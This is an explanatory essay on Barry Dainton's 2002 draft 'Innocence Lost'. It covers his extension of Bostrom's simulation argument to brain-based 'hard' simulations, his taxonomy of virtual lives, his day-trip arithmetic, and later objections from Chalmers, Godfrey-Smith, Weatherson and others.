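# Barry Dainton's "Innocence Lost" and scepticism about living in a simulation

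## The simulation argument and the kinds of simulation Dainton distinguishes

In *Innocence Lost* (2002), Barry Dainton, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, considers the possibility that people who seem to themselves to be living ordinary lives in the early 21st century are really having artificial experiences of such lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened this debate at about the same time with his simulation argument, which concerned conscious beings inside computers. Dainton widens the argument. He argues that even if no computer can be conscious, future people might produce lifelike experiences by acting directly on brains, and might do it often enough to put our own situation in doubt.

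Dainton begins with a thought experiment. Ten people in separate rooms each watch scenes from a television soap opera. One screen shows the original film, with real actors. The other nine show a computer-generated film whose images nobody could tell from the originals. Viewers with only the screen to go by cannot know which film they are watching, and the chance that the people they see are real is one in ten.

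He then replaces the films with streams of consciousness. A "life-stream" is everything a person experiences from birth to death, and yours and mine are of the early 21st-century human type. Suppose that people after the year 2100 learn to make streams of this type easily, and make ten times as many as the 21st century contained. The subjects of these later streams have the same sort of impressions and beliefs as you, but they are wrong about when they live. You have no evidence about when you live that they don't also have. So you are probably one of them, and Dainton gives "only one in ten" as the chance that your experience is happening when it seems to be.

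That figure is slightly off. Ten later streams for each original make eleven in all, so the chance is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. (In the screens example, nine out of ten were fakes, so one in ten was the correct figure.) The error doesn't affect the argument, but Dainton also confuses the ratio of simulated to real streams with the share of real streams in the total elsewhere in the paper.

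### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's article, "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", came out in 2003 after a draft had circulated for a couple of years. It concerns "ancestor simulations", computer simulations of human history in which the simulated people are conscious, and "posthuman" civilisations, whose technology is advanced enough to run them in great numbers. On the restatement that Bostrom (2025) gives in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, at least one of these is true:

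1. Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes posthuman.
2. Posthuman civilisations hardly ever run ancestor simulations in any number.
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

The simulation argument concludes that at least one of three propositions is true but doesn't establish which, so someone can accept it and still doubt that we are in a simulation. Bostrom gives the idea that we are simulated a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure, and he thinks that many of the people who find one of the three propositions obviously true are overconfident.

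Behind the three alternatives is a fraction, f_sim: of all observers with human-type experiences, the share who live in simulations.

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his book on virtual worlds. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman, and suppose that every ancestor simulation simulates all of them. For each civilisation there are then, on average, H unsimulated people and f_P × f_I × N × H simulated ones. Dividing the number of simulated people by the total cancels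 H and gives the formula above.

Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.1), one in ten of those is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.1), and each interested civilisation runs 10,000 of them (N = 10,000). The product is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99. With N still at 10,000, f_sim would drop to a half only if f_P times f_I fell from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. N could also be far larger. In a passage that Dainton quotes, Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, enough to run the entire mental history of humankind in less than a ten-millionth of a second. If N is that large, f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P is minute (the extinction alternative) or f_I is minute (the lack of interest).

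Chalmers notes that many simulations would probably be local, covering much less than all of human history, but he thinks this and similar problems with the formula change the figures by only a couple of orders of magnitude, which a large N can offset. A harder problem is that the formula leaves out beings who have human-type experiences but are neither simulated nor ancestors of posthumans, such as robots, or people whom a posthuman civilisation breeds on another planet to re-enact its history. If there are enough of these beings, f_sim can be low even though nobody went extinct or lost interest, so the argument needs a further assumption about which beings would take fewer resources to produce. In 2011 Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published two patches for a different fault. Either one preserves the original conclusion, according to *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's website on the debate.

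Even a correct count of simulations would say nothing about you or me without two more premises, one about minds and one about probability.

The premise about minds is that the simulated people are conscious. Functionalism would guarantee this, since it holds that to have a mind is to have the right causal organisation, whatever the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. If some state of a computer plays that whole role, the computer is in pain. Substrate independence is the more general claim that conscious experience can arise in suitable non-biological systems, such as computers. Functionalists accept it, but so can others. In 1996 Chalmers explored the view that experiences are non-physical but that laws of nature tie them to functional organisation. On that view, a computer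 with the same fine-grained organisation as your brain would have experiences just like yours. Bostrom needs only the claim that a computer running the right program would in fact be conscious.

Dainton is not a functionalist, because he thinks functionalism leaves out the felt quality of experience, and he regards it as an open question whether computers can be conscious. He therefore objects, in a footnote, that someone who thinks they cannot be conscious may consistently reject all three of Bostrom's alternatives. On this view, humanity could survive and run huge numbers of ancestor simulations, but nobody inside them would feel anything. Since we do feel something, we are not inside one. Chalmers similarly finds it fairly arbitrary that Bostrom lists extinction and lack of interest as alternatives in the conclusion but treats substrate independence as a background assumption. He would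 add the impossibility of conscious simulations to the list.

The premise about probability is the indifference principle. If a known fraction of beings with experiences like mine are simulated, my confidence that I am simulated should equal that fraction. If f_sim is 0.99, I should be 99 per cent confident. Chalmers notes that, under this principle, I should use the expected value of the fraction when it is unknown, so somebody who thinks f_sim is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0 should be 49.5 per cent confident of being simulated. Bostrom supports the principle by asking what would happen if everyone in the group made the same guess. If simulated people greatly outnumber the rest and everyone guesses that they live before the simulations begin, nearly everyone is wrong. Dainton's ten viewers rely on the same principle when they put their chance of seeing real actors at one in ten. Brian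 Weatherson and other philosophers dispute the principle.

### From the 2002 draft to the later papers

*Innocence Lost* is a web draft. Its title page is dated October 2002, when Bostrom's article was still awaiting publication, and Dainton thanks three colleagues "so far" in the last footnote. The PDF is still available on Bostrom's site. A University of Liverpool page, *Virtual Worlds*, lists the paper under 2002 with no journal, and lists a 2012 article on singularities and simulations separately. Dainton's later bibliography also lists the two separately.

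The 2012 article, "On Singularities and Simulations", is a successor to the 2002 draft, though it could easily be mistaken for the published version. Dainton wrote it for a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on a paper by Chalmers about the "singularity", a rapid growth of machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a cleverer one. As Uziel Awret, the guest editor, describes it in his *Introduction* (2012), the article examines uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, and its effect on personal identity. It then returns at length to the possibility that we already live in a virtual world. The draft, by contrast, has only a footnote on personal identity. In *The Singularity*, his reply to the symposium, Chalmers answers Dainton on whether people survive uploading and whether a simulated universe would contain real space.

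### Twelve kinds of virtual life

Dainton defines simulation very broadly. An episode of consciousness is simulated if someone or something produces it in a controlled way by non-standard methods. Simulated experiences are real experiences that differ from ordinary ones only in their origin. A life, or part of one, is virtual when it consists entirely of simulated experiences.

Dainton first divides simulations into complete and partial ones. In a complete simulation, such as the manufactured 21st-century streams of consciousness, every aspect of the experience is artificial. As an example of a partial simulation, he imagines that somebody replaces your memories, beliefs and character with a replica of Napoleon's, and that you then wake in your own bed and see your room in the usual way. A virtual environment experienced by your own unaltered mind is also a partial simulation.

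A hard simulation comes from acting directly on a brain. For example, someone could lie motionless on a couch while implants stimulate the brain's sensory areas and detect intended movements, giving them the full experience of flying a plane through narrow mountain passes. A drug that let people enter and steer a lifelike dream would also produce a hard simulation. A soft simulation comes from running a program on a computer that is not a brain. Dainton's example is a future version of *The Sims*, a game about the daily lives of simulated people, in which the characters are conscious. He admits that the line could blur if future minds run partly on neurons and partly on machinery. Still, the distinction is central to his paper because hard simulations use living brains, so doubts about whether computers can be conscious do not apply to them. That leaves the question of how many hard simulations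 there might be.

In an active simulation, the surroundings are virtual but the subject's own psychology drives their choices, so the pilot on the couch decides when to bank. In a passive simulation, the program fixes all of the subject's experiences in advance, including their decisions. The subject seems to deliberate and choose, and seems to have memories, hopes and fears, but their real psychology is suppressed or does not exist. Dainton classes Robert Nozick's experience machine as a passive simulation. In Nozick's thought experiment, the machine gives its users whatever pleasant life they order.

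In *The Matrix*, machines keep most of humanity dreaming in a virtual city. This is a communal simulation, because several conscious subjects share one environment. Dainton points out that it is also mixed, with hard simulations for the humans and soft ones for the "agents", who are programs. An individual simulation has only one subject, and the other people in it are just part of the simulated environment. Dainton thinks that communal simulations have a better claim to be called real than individual ones, which affects how badly their inhabitants are deceived.

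The remaining pair, original and replacement psychology, concerns whether the subject keeps their own mind. Suppose a worker in the 22nd century spends a couple of days in a virtual England during the Napoleonic wars. The worker's psychology is original if they remember being a tourist, but a replacement if the simulation gives them the memories and beliefs of a typical person of the time. With a replacement psychology, the worker is mistaken about their own mind as well as their surroundings. Replacement applies only to someone who has, or once had, a non-virtual life. A being that has existed only in virtual worlds has no earlier psychology to replace, so Dainton counts its psychology as original, however artificial it may be.

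Three of these pairs (active or passive, communal or individual, original or replacement) combine freely into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. Hard or soft methods could produce each of the eight, which makes sixteen. Dainton then strikes out every kind that is both passive and communal. A community needs members who can affect one another. Suppose that in a passive simulation I shout and you flinch. The script contained the shout and the script contained the flinch, and neither caused the other. Any number of people could go through coordinated hallucinations of the same street at the same moment and never meet. The objection is to the idea itself, so better technology would not help. Four kinds go (with original or replacement psychology, by hard or soft methods) and twelve remain:

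| | Individual | Communal |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | Original or replacement psychology, hard or soft: 4 kinds | Original or replacement psychology, hard or soft: 4 kinds |
| **Passive** | Original or replacement psychology, hard or soft: 4 kinds | None |

Dainton's twelve kinds do not form a tidy scheme. By his earlier definition, a tourist who keeps their own mind is in a partial simulation, but he also lists that combination among virtual lives. The soft kinds with replacement psychology require a subject who once lived an ordinary life and now runs on a computer, so they have no instances unless uploading is possible. The kinds also differ in how much they bear on whether you are simulated. A visitor from the 22nd century who remembers the 22nd century does not have experiences like yours. Among hard simulations that people enter for a few hours or days, only those that replace the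 visitor's psychology could be your present experience.

### Machines, brains and artificial worlds

Dainton's *Natural evil* (*Religious Studies*, 2018) contains a simpler scheme. The paper asks why a good and all-powerful God would allow earthquakes and diseases, and proposes that we may live in a virtual world whose far-from-perfect designers are to blame. The 2002 draft has a paragraph on this idea. For this purpose, how someone might make a world matters most, and Dainton describes three ways.

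In a Type-1 simulation, machines generate the inhabitants' minds as well as their surroundings. Dainton's example is Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which computers run hells with billions of conscious inmates. In a Type-2 simulation, a machine controls the experience of a living human brain. For example, a child in the early 22nd century has a history lesson by spending a few hours as an ordinary person of the early 21st, remembering nothing of their own life until it is over. Type-1 and Type-2 correspond respectively to the soft and hard simulations of 2002, except that Type-2 requires a machine and so excludes the dream drug. Both types can still vary in whether their subjects are free or scripted.

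Type-3 simulations are artificial physical worlds. In *The Truman Show* the hero lives, without knowing it, among actors on a vast television set under a dome. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* aliens have built the whole Earth, and its population doesn't know. Such worlds can also be miniature. Dainton mentions Kandor, the city of six million people that Superman keeps in a bottle.

Truman would not have counted as living a virtual life on Dainton's 2002 account, because his brain works normally and he sees solid streets with his own eyes; only the place is artificial. He qualifies in the later paper because Dainton defines a virtual world as a sub-universe created by members of a technologically advanced society, and not directly by God. Truman is badly wrong about his neighbours and the sky, but he has the body he thinks he has, and the street is made of ordinary matter.

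## Could there be many simulations if computers are not conscious?

The people in Bostrom's ancestor simulations exist only as software, so if software cannot be conscious, his argument gives us no reason to worry that we are simulated. Dainton thinks software may well be incapable of consciousness, because he rejects functionalism for leaving out how experiences feel. Some functionalists reply that this felt quality is irrelevant or an illusion, but Dainton finds this entirely unpersuasive.

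If functionalism is false, the answer depends on which rival theory is true. Descartes thought that minds were immaterial souls, and on that view a computer program would very probably lack one. On the law-based view that Chalmers explored in 1996, the program would be conscious. Dainton adds that felt qualities may be physical properties of a certain kind, in which case human consciousness might require a human brain or something biologically similar. Nobody knows which brain processes produce experience, so he cannot rule out that silicon could produce it too, but he calls the possibility "quite remote" if materialism is true. He gives little support for "remote", because if we don't know which processes matter, we also don't know how hard they are to reproduce.

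### Why a copy of a brain might feel nothing

Later philosophers have offered more specific reasons for doubt. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) tentatively accepts a picture of the brain from the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen. In this picture, neurons send each other sharp pulses, but slower electrical rhythms also spread across large groups of cells. The rhythms make pulses more or less likely, and the pulses alter the rhythms. If experience depends on both, a computer that calculates the rhythms by writing numbers into memory only represents them. Godfrey-Smith thinks experience needs a physical version of the process.

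Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a running simulation has real dynamics, because parts of the computer affect other parts in patterns with the same structure as the brain's. The two philosophers disagree about how much physical detail the copy must preserve. Chalmers hopes for evidence from patients whose neurons are gradually replaced with artificial parts. If the patients still behave normally and don't report that their experience is fading, this would support the view that machines can be conscious. Godfrey-Smith expects every replacement to change the brain's timing a little, and sees no reason to assume that experience would survive the accumulated changes. Chalmers thinks small timing changes don't matter, since biological noise already produces them in ordinary brains.

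In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) distinguish analogue from digital computing. The mercury in a thermometer measures temperature by expanding. A digital computer can represent that expansion with numbers, but nothing in it expands. Summers and Arvan read recent neuroscience as increasingly suggesting that brains are analogue, because pulses of different sizes have different effects and neurons influence one another through continuously varying electric fields. Suppose panpsychism is also true, meaning that consciousness or its ingredients are basic properties of matter, like mass and charge. (Panqualityism, a related view, says this of qualities such as redness.) A digital copy of a brain might then manipulate numbers that stand for these properties without combining the properties themselves in the right way, in which case its subject would have incoherent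 experiences or none.

Future people might try to build analogue copies of brains instead, but Summers and Arvan suspect that a machine that reproduced enough of the brain's physical features would simply be another brain. They argue that Bostrom isn't entitled to assume that panpsychism is false and digital consciousness is possible, though they don't claim that panpsychism is true or that digital consciousness is impossible. If they are right to doubt digital consciousness, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a biological brain connected to one, a case Dainton had described nineteen years earlier.

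### Implants and directed dreams

Hard simulations use living brains, so they avoid the dispute about whether computers can be conscious. Dainton describes two ways to make them. The first uses implants like those of the pilot on the couch. He imagines children growing up with these devices deep in their heads, with the implants keeping pace with the developing brain. The implants control sensation and can temporarily override real memories with false ones. The false memories matter most for Dainton's argument, because without them visitors would know they were visiting a simulation.

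A materialist might worry that so much implanted hardware would stop a brain from producing any experience. Dainton answers that neurons would still produce the experience. The implants would only control when the neurons fire, which experimenters can already do on a small scale.

Dualists should also accept that hard simulations are possible. Even if experience occurs in an immaterial soul, what we see and hear clearly depends on the brain. Alcohol impairs thinking as well as balance, and brain damage can change someone's character or destroy their memories. So conscious memory probably draws on information stored in the brain, and someone who altered this information could probably give a 23rd-century person the apparent memories of someone from the 21st.

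In his later paper on natural evil, Dainton considers a stricter dualist, who holds that thought and decision take place wholly in the soul, where no machine can control them. He replies that control of the senses is enough for a virtual world. This is true for somebody who has lived in the virtual world since birth, but not for the day trips in *Innocence Lost*, because a visitor whose memories stayed intact would remember the 23rd century.

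The other method is the drug for entering and steering a lifelike dream. Ordinary dreamers build detailed worlds without equipment, often from little information. After watching a film set in the 17th century, for example, people may dream of the period in more depth than the film showed. Dainton suggests that a safe drug could exploit this ability, with some reading or video beforehand to supply the setting. He thinks that no philosophical theory of mind rules this out, and that the drug could arrive "perhaps quite soon".

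The drug would have to produce more realistic experiences than dreams do. Bostrom points out that dreams usually convince the dreamer even though they are full of fantastic anomalies. This shows that people are easy to fool while dreaming, but not that a dream could be as stable and detailed as ordinary waking life. Dainton doubts that ordinary dreams are a threat, because he suspects his own are coarser and less vivid than waking life.

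Implants face a difficulty of scale because an experience can involve receptors all over the body. Discussions of virtual reality tend to use vision as the model, but *Simulation Scenarios* (Godfrey-Smith 2025) considers a skateboard crash, with its jolts, scrapes, tangled limbs and moment upside down. Godfrey-Smith allows that this experience may be possible to simulate, so the difficulty is a reason to expect slow progress, not proof that implants must fail.

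Dainton's forecasts about computing power have held up well. In 2002 he cited estimates that supercomputers would match the brain between 2010 and 2025. He later put the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and in 2025 the fastest supercomputer, El Capitan in California, performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Brain interfaces have much further to go, though he allowed a century for them. The implant that the company Neuralink was testing in paralysed people in 2025 and early 2026 has about a thousand electrodes, while the brain has nearly a hundred billion neurons. The implant reads intended movements but does not supply a virtual world or false memories.

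### The arithmetic of day trips

A few hard simulations would not give us serious reason to think we are in one. Bostrom similarly says that if only a tiny proportion of brains are in vats, we have no ground for seriously doubting that ours are in our skulls. Dainton's argument therefore needs many hard simulations. He counts them in day-streams because few people would want to spend much of their lives in a simulation.

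Dainton assumes a world population of 6 billion in 2002, which gives about 2.2 × 10¹² real day-streams for the year. He then supposes that once hard simulations become commonplace, everybody takes one day-long trip to 2002 in their lifetime. If humanity continues for 10,000 generations with an average population of 10 billion, there will be 10¹⁴ simulated day-streams, or about 46 for each real one, which Dainton rounds to 50. A million generations of 100 billion people would give 10¹⁷.

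Dainton also considers what happens if only one person in a thousand ever goes, but he works this out only for the larger future. The smaller one gives a very different result:

| Future | Who visits 2002 | Simulated day-streams | Simulated for each real one | Chance that your day is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 generations of 10 billion | Everyone | 10¹⁴ | 46 | 98% |
| 10,000 generations of 10 billion | One in a thousand | 10¹¹ | 0.046 | 4% |
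| 1,000,000 generations of 100 billion | Everyone | 10¹⁷ | 46,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 generations of 100 billion | One in a thousand | 10¹⁴ | 46 | 98% |

The last column assumes that your confidence should match the proportion. For an even chance, about one person in 46 must make the trip in the smaller future, but only one in 46,000 in the larger. So if few people are interested, the conclusion holds only if humanity lasts an extraordinarily long time. Even the smaller future lasts 250,000 years, at 25 years to a generation.

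The choice of destination matters just as much. A life of eighty years contains about 29,000 days, and Dainton's travellers spend one of them in a simulation, so simulated days are a tiny fraction of all the days people live after the technology arrives. They outnumber the real days of 2002 only because everyone goes to the same year. If the travellers in the smaller future spread their trips evenly over a thousand different years, one trip in a thousand would go to 2002, and the chance would again be 4 per cent. A longer future would have more travellers, but they would also have more history to visit. Lives run entirely in software have no such limit, because one computer could run any number of them without taking up any real person's time.

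Dainton mentions sources of simulations that do not depend on humanity having a future. Aliens who decoded our radio and television signals could induce rough approximations of human life in their own minds, perhaps long after our extinction. And if the philosopher David Lewis was right that every logically possible world is as real as this one, there are infinitely many brains in vats with experiences like yours, though Dainton concedes that few philosophers believe in such worlds. Dainton suggests pairing each simulated stream of consciousness with a real one, which would make the odds of being real fifty-fifty at best, but infinite collections can be paired in many ways. Bostrom regards the ratio as undefined when both numbers are infinite, and proposes comparing how common each kind of observation is within larger and larger regions of space. It is not obvious how to apply that method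 to Lewis's worlds, which have no spatial relation to one another.

### Would anyone want a life like ours?

Summers and Arvan accept that connected brains could be simulated but think very few would have experiences like ours. A civilisation advanced enough to do this would probably have made its own world better than the present one. People who enter virtual worlds today mostly want magic, superpowers and a chance to save the world, so they would have little reason to choose a life with so much tedium, or one with disease, bereavement and failure. A player can also leave a dull game, whereas the only evident way out of our world is death. A society that survived long enough to have the technology would probably also have outgrown any wish to enslave people by connecting them by force.

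Much of this assumes a long stay. Someone who would refuse to spend seventy years as a 21st-century office worker might still be curious to try it for a day. The lack of an apparent exit is no evidence against such a short visit either, because a visitor with replaced memories would not know that the visit was about to end. But people's tastes do affect how many would visit, and in the smaller future even a modest fall in that number would matter.

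Godfrey-Smith questions the motive further. A research project would hardly need to simulate a whole world when a small region for a short time would do, and creating a world like ours for recreation would be rather sadistic. The simulation argument is supposed to start from what we already believe about science and about what intelligent agents want, so he thinks it loses much of its force whenever its defenders resort to "who knows why they'd do it?" He adds that biological set-ups take a lot of resources, because somebody has to feed the bodies, so large numbers are feasible only with conscious software, which he doubts is possible.

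Chalmers answers that people would build simulated universes for the reasons they build simulations now, such as science, engineering and prediction. He suggests that even a doubter should accept a 10 per cent chance that conscious software people are possible and a 10 per cent chance that somebody would make many of them, which gives a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. Godfrey-Smith accepts the first figure but thinks there is far less than a 1 per cent chance that anyone would make billions of such people in enough detail to include all their showers and skateboard crashes.

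Chalmers agrees that connected brains would be harder to produce in large numbers than software. This is a good objection to warehouses of brains in vats, but not to Dainton's day trips, because the travellers' brains already exist and the travellers would need food that day anyway.

Dainton also offers specific motives. One is education, from school history lessons to research by historians who want to know what a period was like. This explains why people would visit ordinary lives, which Summers and Arvan find hard to explain. But it doesn't explain why they would forget who they were, and only those who forget are in a position like yours. A pupil who remembered the 22nd century could compare it with the 21st, and might learn more.

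Dainton expects entertainment to account for far more trips, through immersive successors to soap operas and computer games. He notes the huge popularity of *The Sims*, which shows a taste for domestic life, though its players direct the characters from outside and can make them rich. Dainton accepts elsewhere that future people would be more interested in some lives than others, and that anyone leading an especially interesting life is therefore more likely than average to be simulated. By the same reasoning, someone having a dull or wretched day should think it less likely that they are simulated.

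His last motive is curiosity about this period in particular. Later people might want to know what it was like to learn for the first time that one's life could be a simulation. They might also want to recover the innocence of people who had never thought of it, and could do so only by forgetting. The wish for innocence would send travellers to any earlier century, so it does little for 2002. The wish to make the discovery is more specific, but it gives a reason to visit the few people who were thinking about simulations in 2002, not the other six billion. Those few have more to worry about than the average figures suggest. (Dainton's last footnote warns that readers may feel it unwise to dwell on the matter.)

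### Ethics and the prospects for a ban

Even if many people wanted simulations, they might hold back for moral reasons. Dainton considers the objection that a simulated life has less value than a real one with the same experiences, and that it is wrong to impose an inferior existence on others. He replies that a life of lesser value can still be worth living, and so worth creating. He also doubts that all simulated lives have less value. Nozick thought that few people would connect themselves permanently to his experience machine, because such machines live "our lives for us". Dainton agrees, but this complaint applies to passive simulations. In an active, communal one, people make their own choices and affect one another, and he sees no reason why lacking a material world should make their lives much worse if they cannot detect the difference.

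An ancestor simulation would also reproduce every plague and famine. Schwitzgebel (2024) says in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that if we are simulated, the badness of the world would seem to reflect its makers' cruelty or "callous disregard". Dainton's defence is that most people are glad to have existed, so it might even be wrong not to create such a world. That gives the makers a reason to create people, but not to include diseases such as malaria. Day trips avoid the problem, since they bring nobody into existence and the travellers choose what to undergo.

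Consent also matters to the objection from deception. Whoever runs an ancestor simulation deceives billions of people for thousands of subjective years, and Dainton allows that future people might refrain for this reason. But he sees nothing wrong with a tired worker choosing to believe for two days that they live in 1810. This seems right for an adult who knows what they are agreeing to, but less so for his history lessons, because a child in a compulsory class has not freely chosen to forget who they are.

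Later generations might instead ban lifelike simulations out of self-interest. They will know the simulation argument, and may realise that unless they restrict simulations they can never be confident that their own lives are real. Dainton doubts they will. The public and powerful companies would oppose a ban on popular entertainment. Most people will not take the argument seriously until they have experienced a simulation themselves, and by then billions of simulations will have taken place. A ban would also have to last for ever, and nobody could be sure that their descendants would keep it.

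These are good reasons to expect that no ban would be complete and permanent, but a partial ban could still make a difference. If it cut the number of trips to a thousandth, the chance of being simulated in the smaller future would fall from 98 to 4 per cent.

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the journal *Analysis*, bases a stronger argument from self-interest on work by the philosopher Preston Greene. A civilisation that doesn't know whether it is simulated has reason to fear making conscious simulations. These might overload the computer it runs on, or lead whoever runs that computer to switch it off. Even if one more layer of simulation is safe, its inhabitants may add another, and finite computing power cannot support endless layers. The article concludes that advanced civilisations will probably not make conscious simulations.

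This fear is about computers that run whole worlds of conscious people. A traveller who takes Dainton's drug doesn't add another mind or require another computer. If our world is software, the computer running it already simulates the traveller's brain, including its nightly dreams.

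## Does counting simulations give a reason to think we are in one?

Dainton does not conclude that we are simulated, because nobody knows how the future will turn out. He concludes that three beliefs are in tension:

A. Humanity will have a long and successful future.

B. People will be able to make realistic simulations of any known type of human life, and will make them often and in many forms.

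C. You and I live in the early 21st century.

Dainton argues that the more confident you are of A and B together, the less confident you should be of C. Neither A nor B is enough alone, because humanity could last a million years without making a simulation, and a few centuries of day trips might produce too few simulated days to matter.

In the smaller of Dainton's two futures, where everyone takes one trip to 2002, about 98 per cent of the days that seem to be in 2002 are simulated. If you give that future a 50 per cent chance, you should be about 49 per cent confident that you are in a simulation, which leaves at most 51 per cent for C. To be 95 per cent confident of C, you can give that future only about a 5 per cent chance. Dainton doesn't say which belief you should revise.

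### Aliens and other universes

Dainton says the argument could still apply if humanity dies out soon, because aliens who pick up our broadcasts could run the simulations. The BBC's radio coverage of the 1936 Berlin Olympics was probably the first signal that aliens could have picked up, and many have followed. Alien historians might simulate the last decades of human history many times, with small changes, to see how we could have survived. Bostrom suggested to Dainton that aliens might not need signals, because they could simulate lives like ours while studying what DNA-based creatures can experience.

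This is most worrying for people who think computers can be conscious. If computers can't be, the aliens would have to hallucinate human lives in their own brains, and nobody can estimate how often they would do that or how closely the result would resemble our experience. Whatever destroys us might also destroy other technological species, so evidence that we are doomed could also be evidence that fewer aliens exist to simulate us.

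Dainton also appeals to other universes. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that every black hole produces a new universe, and if this process has no beginning or end, there could be infinitely many planets like Earth. Modal realism, Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real, also implies infinitely many real and simulated lives. Dainton pairs the real lives with the simulated ones to reach his odds of at best fifty-fifty.

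Pairing doesn't determine the odds, though. We can number the real streams R1, R2, R3 and so on without end, and the simulated ones S1, S2, S3 and so on. Matching R1 with S1, R2 with S2 and so on makes the two kinds look equally common. But matching R1 with the first ten simulated streams, R2 with the next ten, and so on also leaves no stream over, and it makes simulated streams look ten times as common. Matching each simulated stream with ten real ones gives the opposite result. So Dainton has no more reason to say "at best" than "at worst".

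In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, David Builes considers infinitely many people in identical rooms. If each person must be equally confident of being in each room, their confidence in any one room must be zero. Yet they are certain to be in some room, and infinitely many zeros add up to zero. Builes is willing to give up the rule that probabilities must add up across infinitely many cases, but he also offers a version of the indifference principle restricted to finite numbers of cases. That version doesn't give you a probability of being simulated if there are infinitely many simulated people. Builes further argues that modal realism threatens to undermine inductive reasoning, which may be a worse problem for modal realists than the possibility that they are simulated.

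### The Doomsday argument

Dainton thinks his reasoning can also defend A against the Doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed. The Doomsday argument assumes that you are a typical human being. If you forgot your surname, you would expect to find it near the middle of the telephone directory, not on the first page. You should likewise expect to live at a time when a good share of all humans live. If humanity has a long future, you are among the very first humans, so a long future is less likely than you thought.

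Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 100 trillion, the figure for Dainton's smaller future. A person picked at random is 500 times as likely to live in 2002 in the first case as in the second. If you began 90 per cent confident of the larger total, taking into account when you live should reduce your confidence to less than 2 per cent.

Dainton replies that you may not know when you live. If you expect humanity to last, the simulation argument should make you think you probably live later than you seem to, in the long period that contains most human experience. A typical person would live then, so you have no reason to become less optimistic about humanity's future.

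He says anyone who is optimistic about humanity's survival can give this reply, but it depends on B as well as A. If humanity had a long future with few simulations, you would be among the first humans, and the Doomsday argument would still count against such a future.

Even if B is true, day trips only partly counter the argument. In the smaller future, they multiply the number of days that seem to be in 2002 by about 47. If we count days of experience rather than people, this cuts the factor of 500 to about 11, and your confidence in the long future falls from 90 per cent to 46 per cent. It still falls because travellers spend only one day of their lives in 2002, so experiencing 2002 is still unusual for them. Conscious software has no such limit, so it could remove the remaining fall.

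We can also resist the Doomsday argument without supposing that we live in the future, by questioning its assumption that we should expect to be typical. Chalmers doubts this assumption in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* because it would also seem to show that ants aren't conscious. If they were, nearly all conscious beings would be ants or something simpler, and we would be very atypical. The simulation argument doesn't need this assumption, since it compares us only with beings whose experiences are like ours.

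### Which beings should we count?

Brian Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), accepts for the sake of argument that simulated people will far outnumber unsimulated people, but he denies that this gives each of us a reason to think we are simulated. That inference relies on the indifference principle, which he argues is false on some readings and too weak to support it on others.

The principle can't apply to every property, since I can know that I like spaghetti westerns even if few people do. Restricting it to things I don't know about myself doesn't help. Weatherson imagines a woman called Rat who once stubbed her toe while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball and drinking vodka in a rocking chair. He defines a "suman" as either a human who has had that experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Almost nobody has had it, so if 90 per cent of people are simulated, about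 90 per cent are sumans. By the principle, Rat should then be 90 per cent confident that she is simulated and 90 per cent confident that she is a suman. But Rat remembers the experience, so she can be a suman only if she is human, and she can't consistently be 90 per cent confident that she is human and 90 per cent confident that she is simulated.

"Suman" is an artificial category, but Weatherson argues that no purely formal rule will exclude it without also excluding "simulated". Chalmers's version of the principle avoids the contradiction because it applies only to beings whose experiences are exactly like one's own. Everyone with exactly the same experiences as Rat remembers the toe, so within that group the sumans are the humans.

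This raises another problem, because there may be nobody whose experiences exactly match mine. Weatherson makes this point in a blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004), and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed it. On our standard picture of the world, I am sitting in a room with particular books on the shelves, and people in the distant future may simulate the 21st century. They will have no record of my shelves, so none of the people they simulate will see exactly these books. If I accept the whole picture, I can therefore tell that I am the person in the room and not one of the simulated people.

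Chalmers answers that my particular experiences don't favour either possibility. Any feature of them that was more common among simulated or unsimulated people would be a sign, and he has already limited the comparison to beings who share all such signs with us. Carlsmith also thinks that seeing my particular books is a bad reason to be confident that I am not simulated. He imagines a scientist about to make nine simulated copies of her own experience that are perfect except for a few random specks of light. It would be silly for her to look at her own specks and conclude that she must be the original. But he thinks this shows that the argument has to assume that, before we look, a world where a simulated person sees my books is roughly as likely as one where an unsimulated person does. Carlsmith finds this approach more promising than counting simulations within our standard picture, though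 he remains wary of it.

Dainton's travellers would mostly spend their day as some typical person of 2002, so hardly any would see your shelves. In his later paper on natural evil, Dainton imagines implants that record a mountaineer's sensations, and perhaps thoughts and memories, for other people to relive. Such recordings could reproduce someone's experiences exactly, but only if that person had worn the implants, and nobody in 2002 had. With the dream drug, travellers would imagine the books themselves, and any titles would seem as ordinary to them as yours do to you. So Dainton needs Carlsmith's assumption too.

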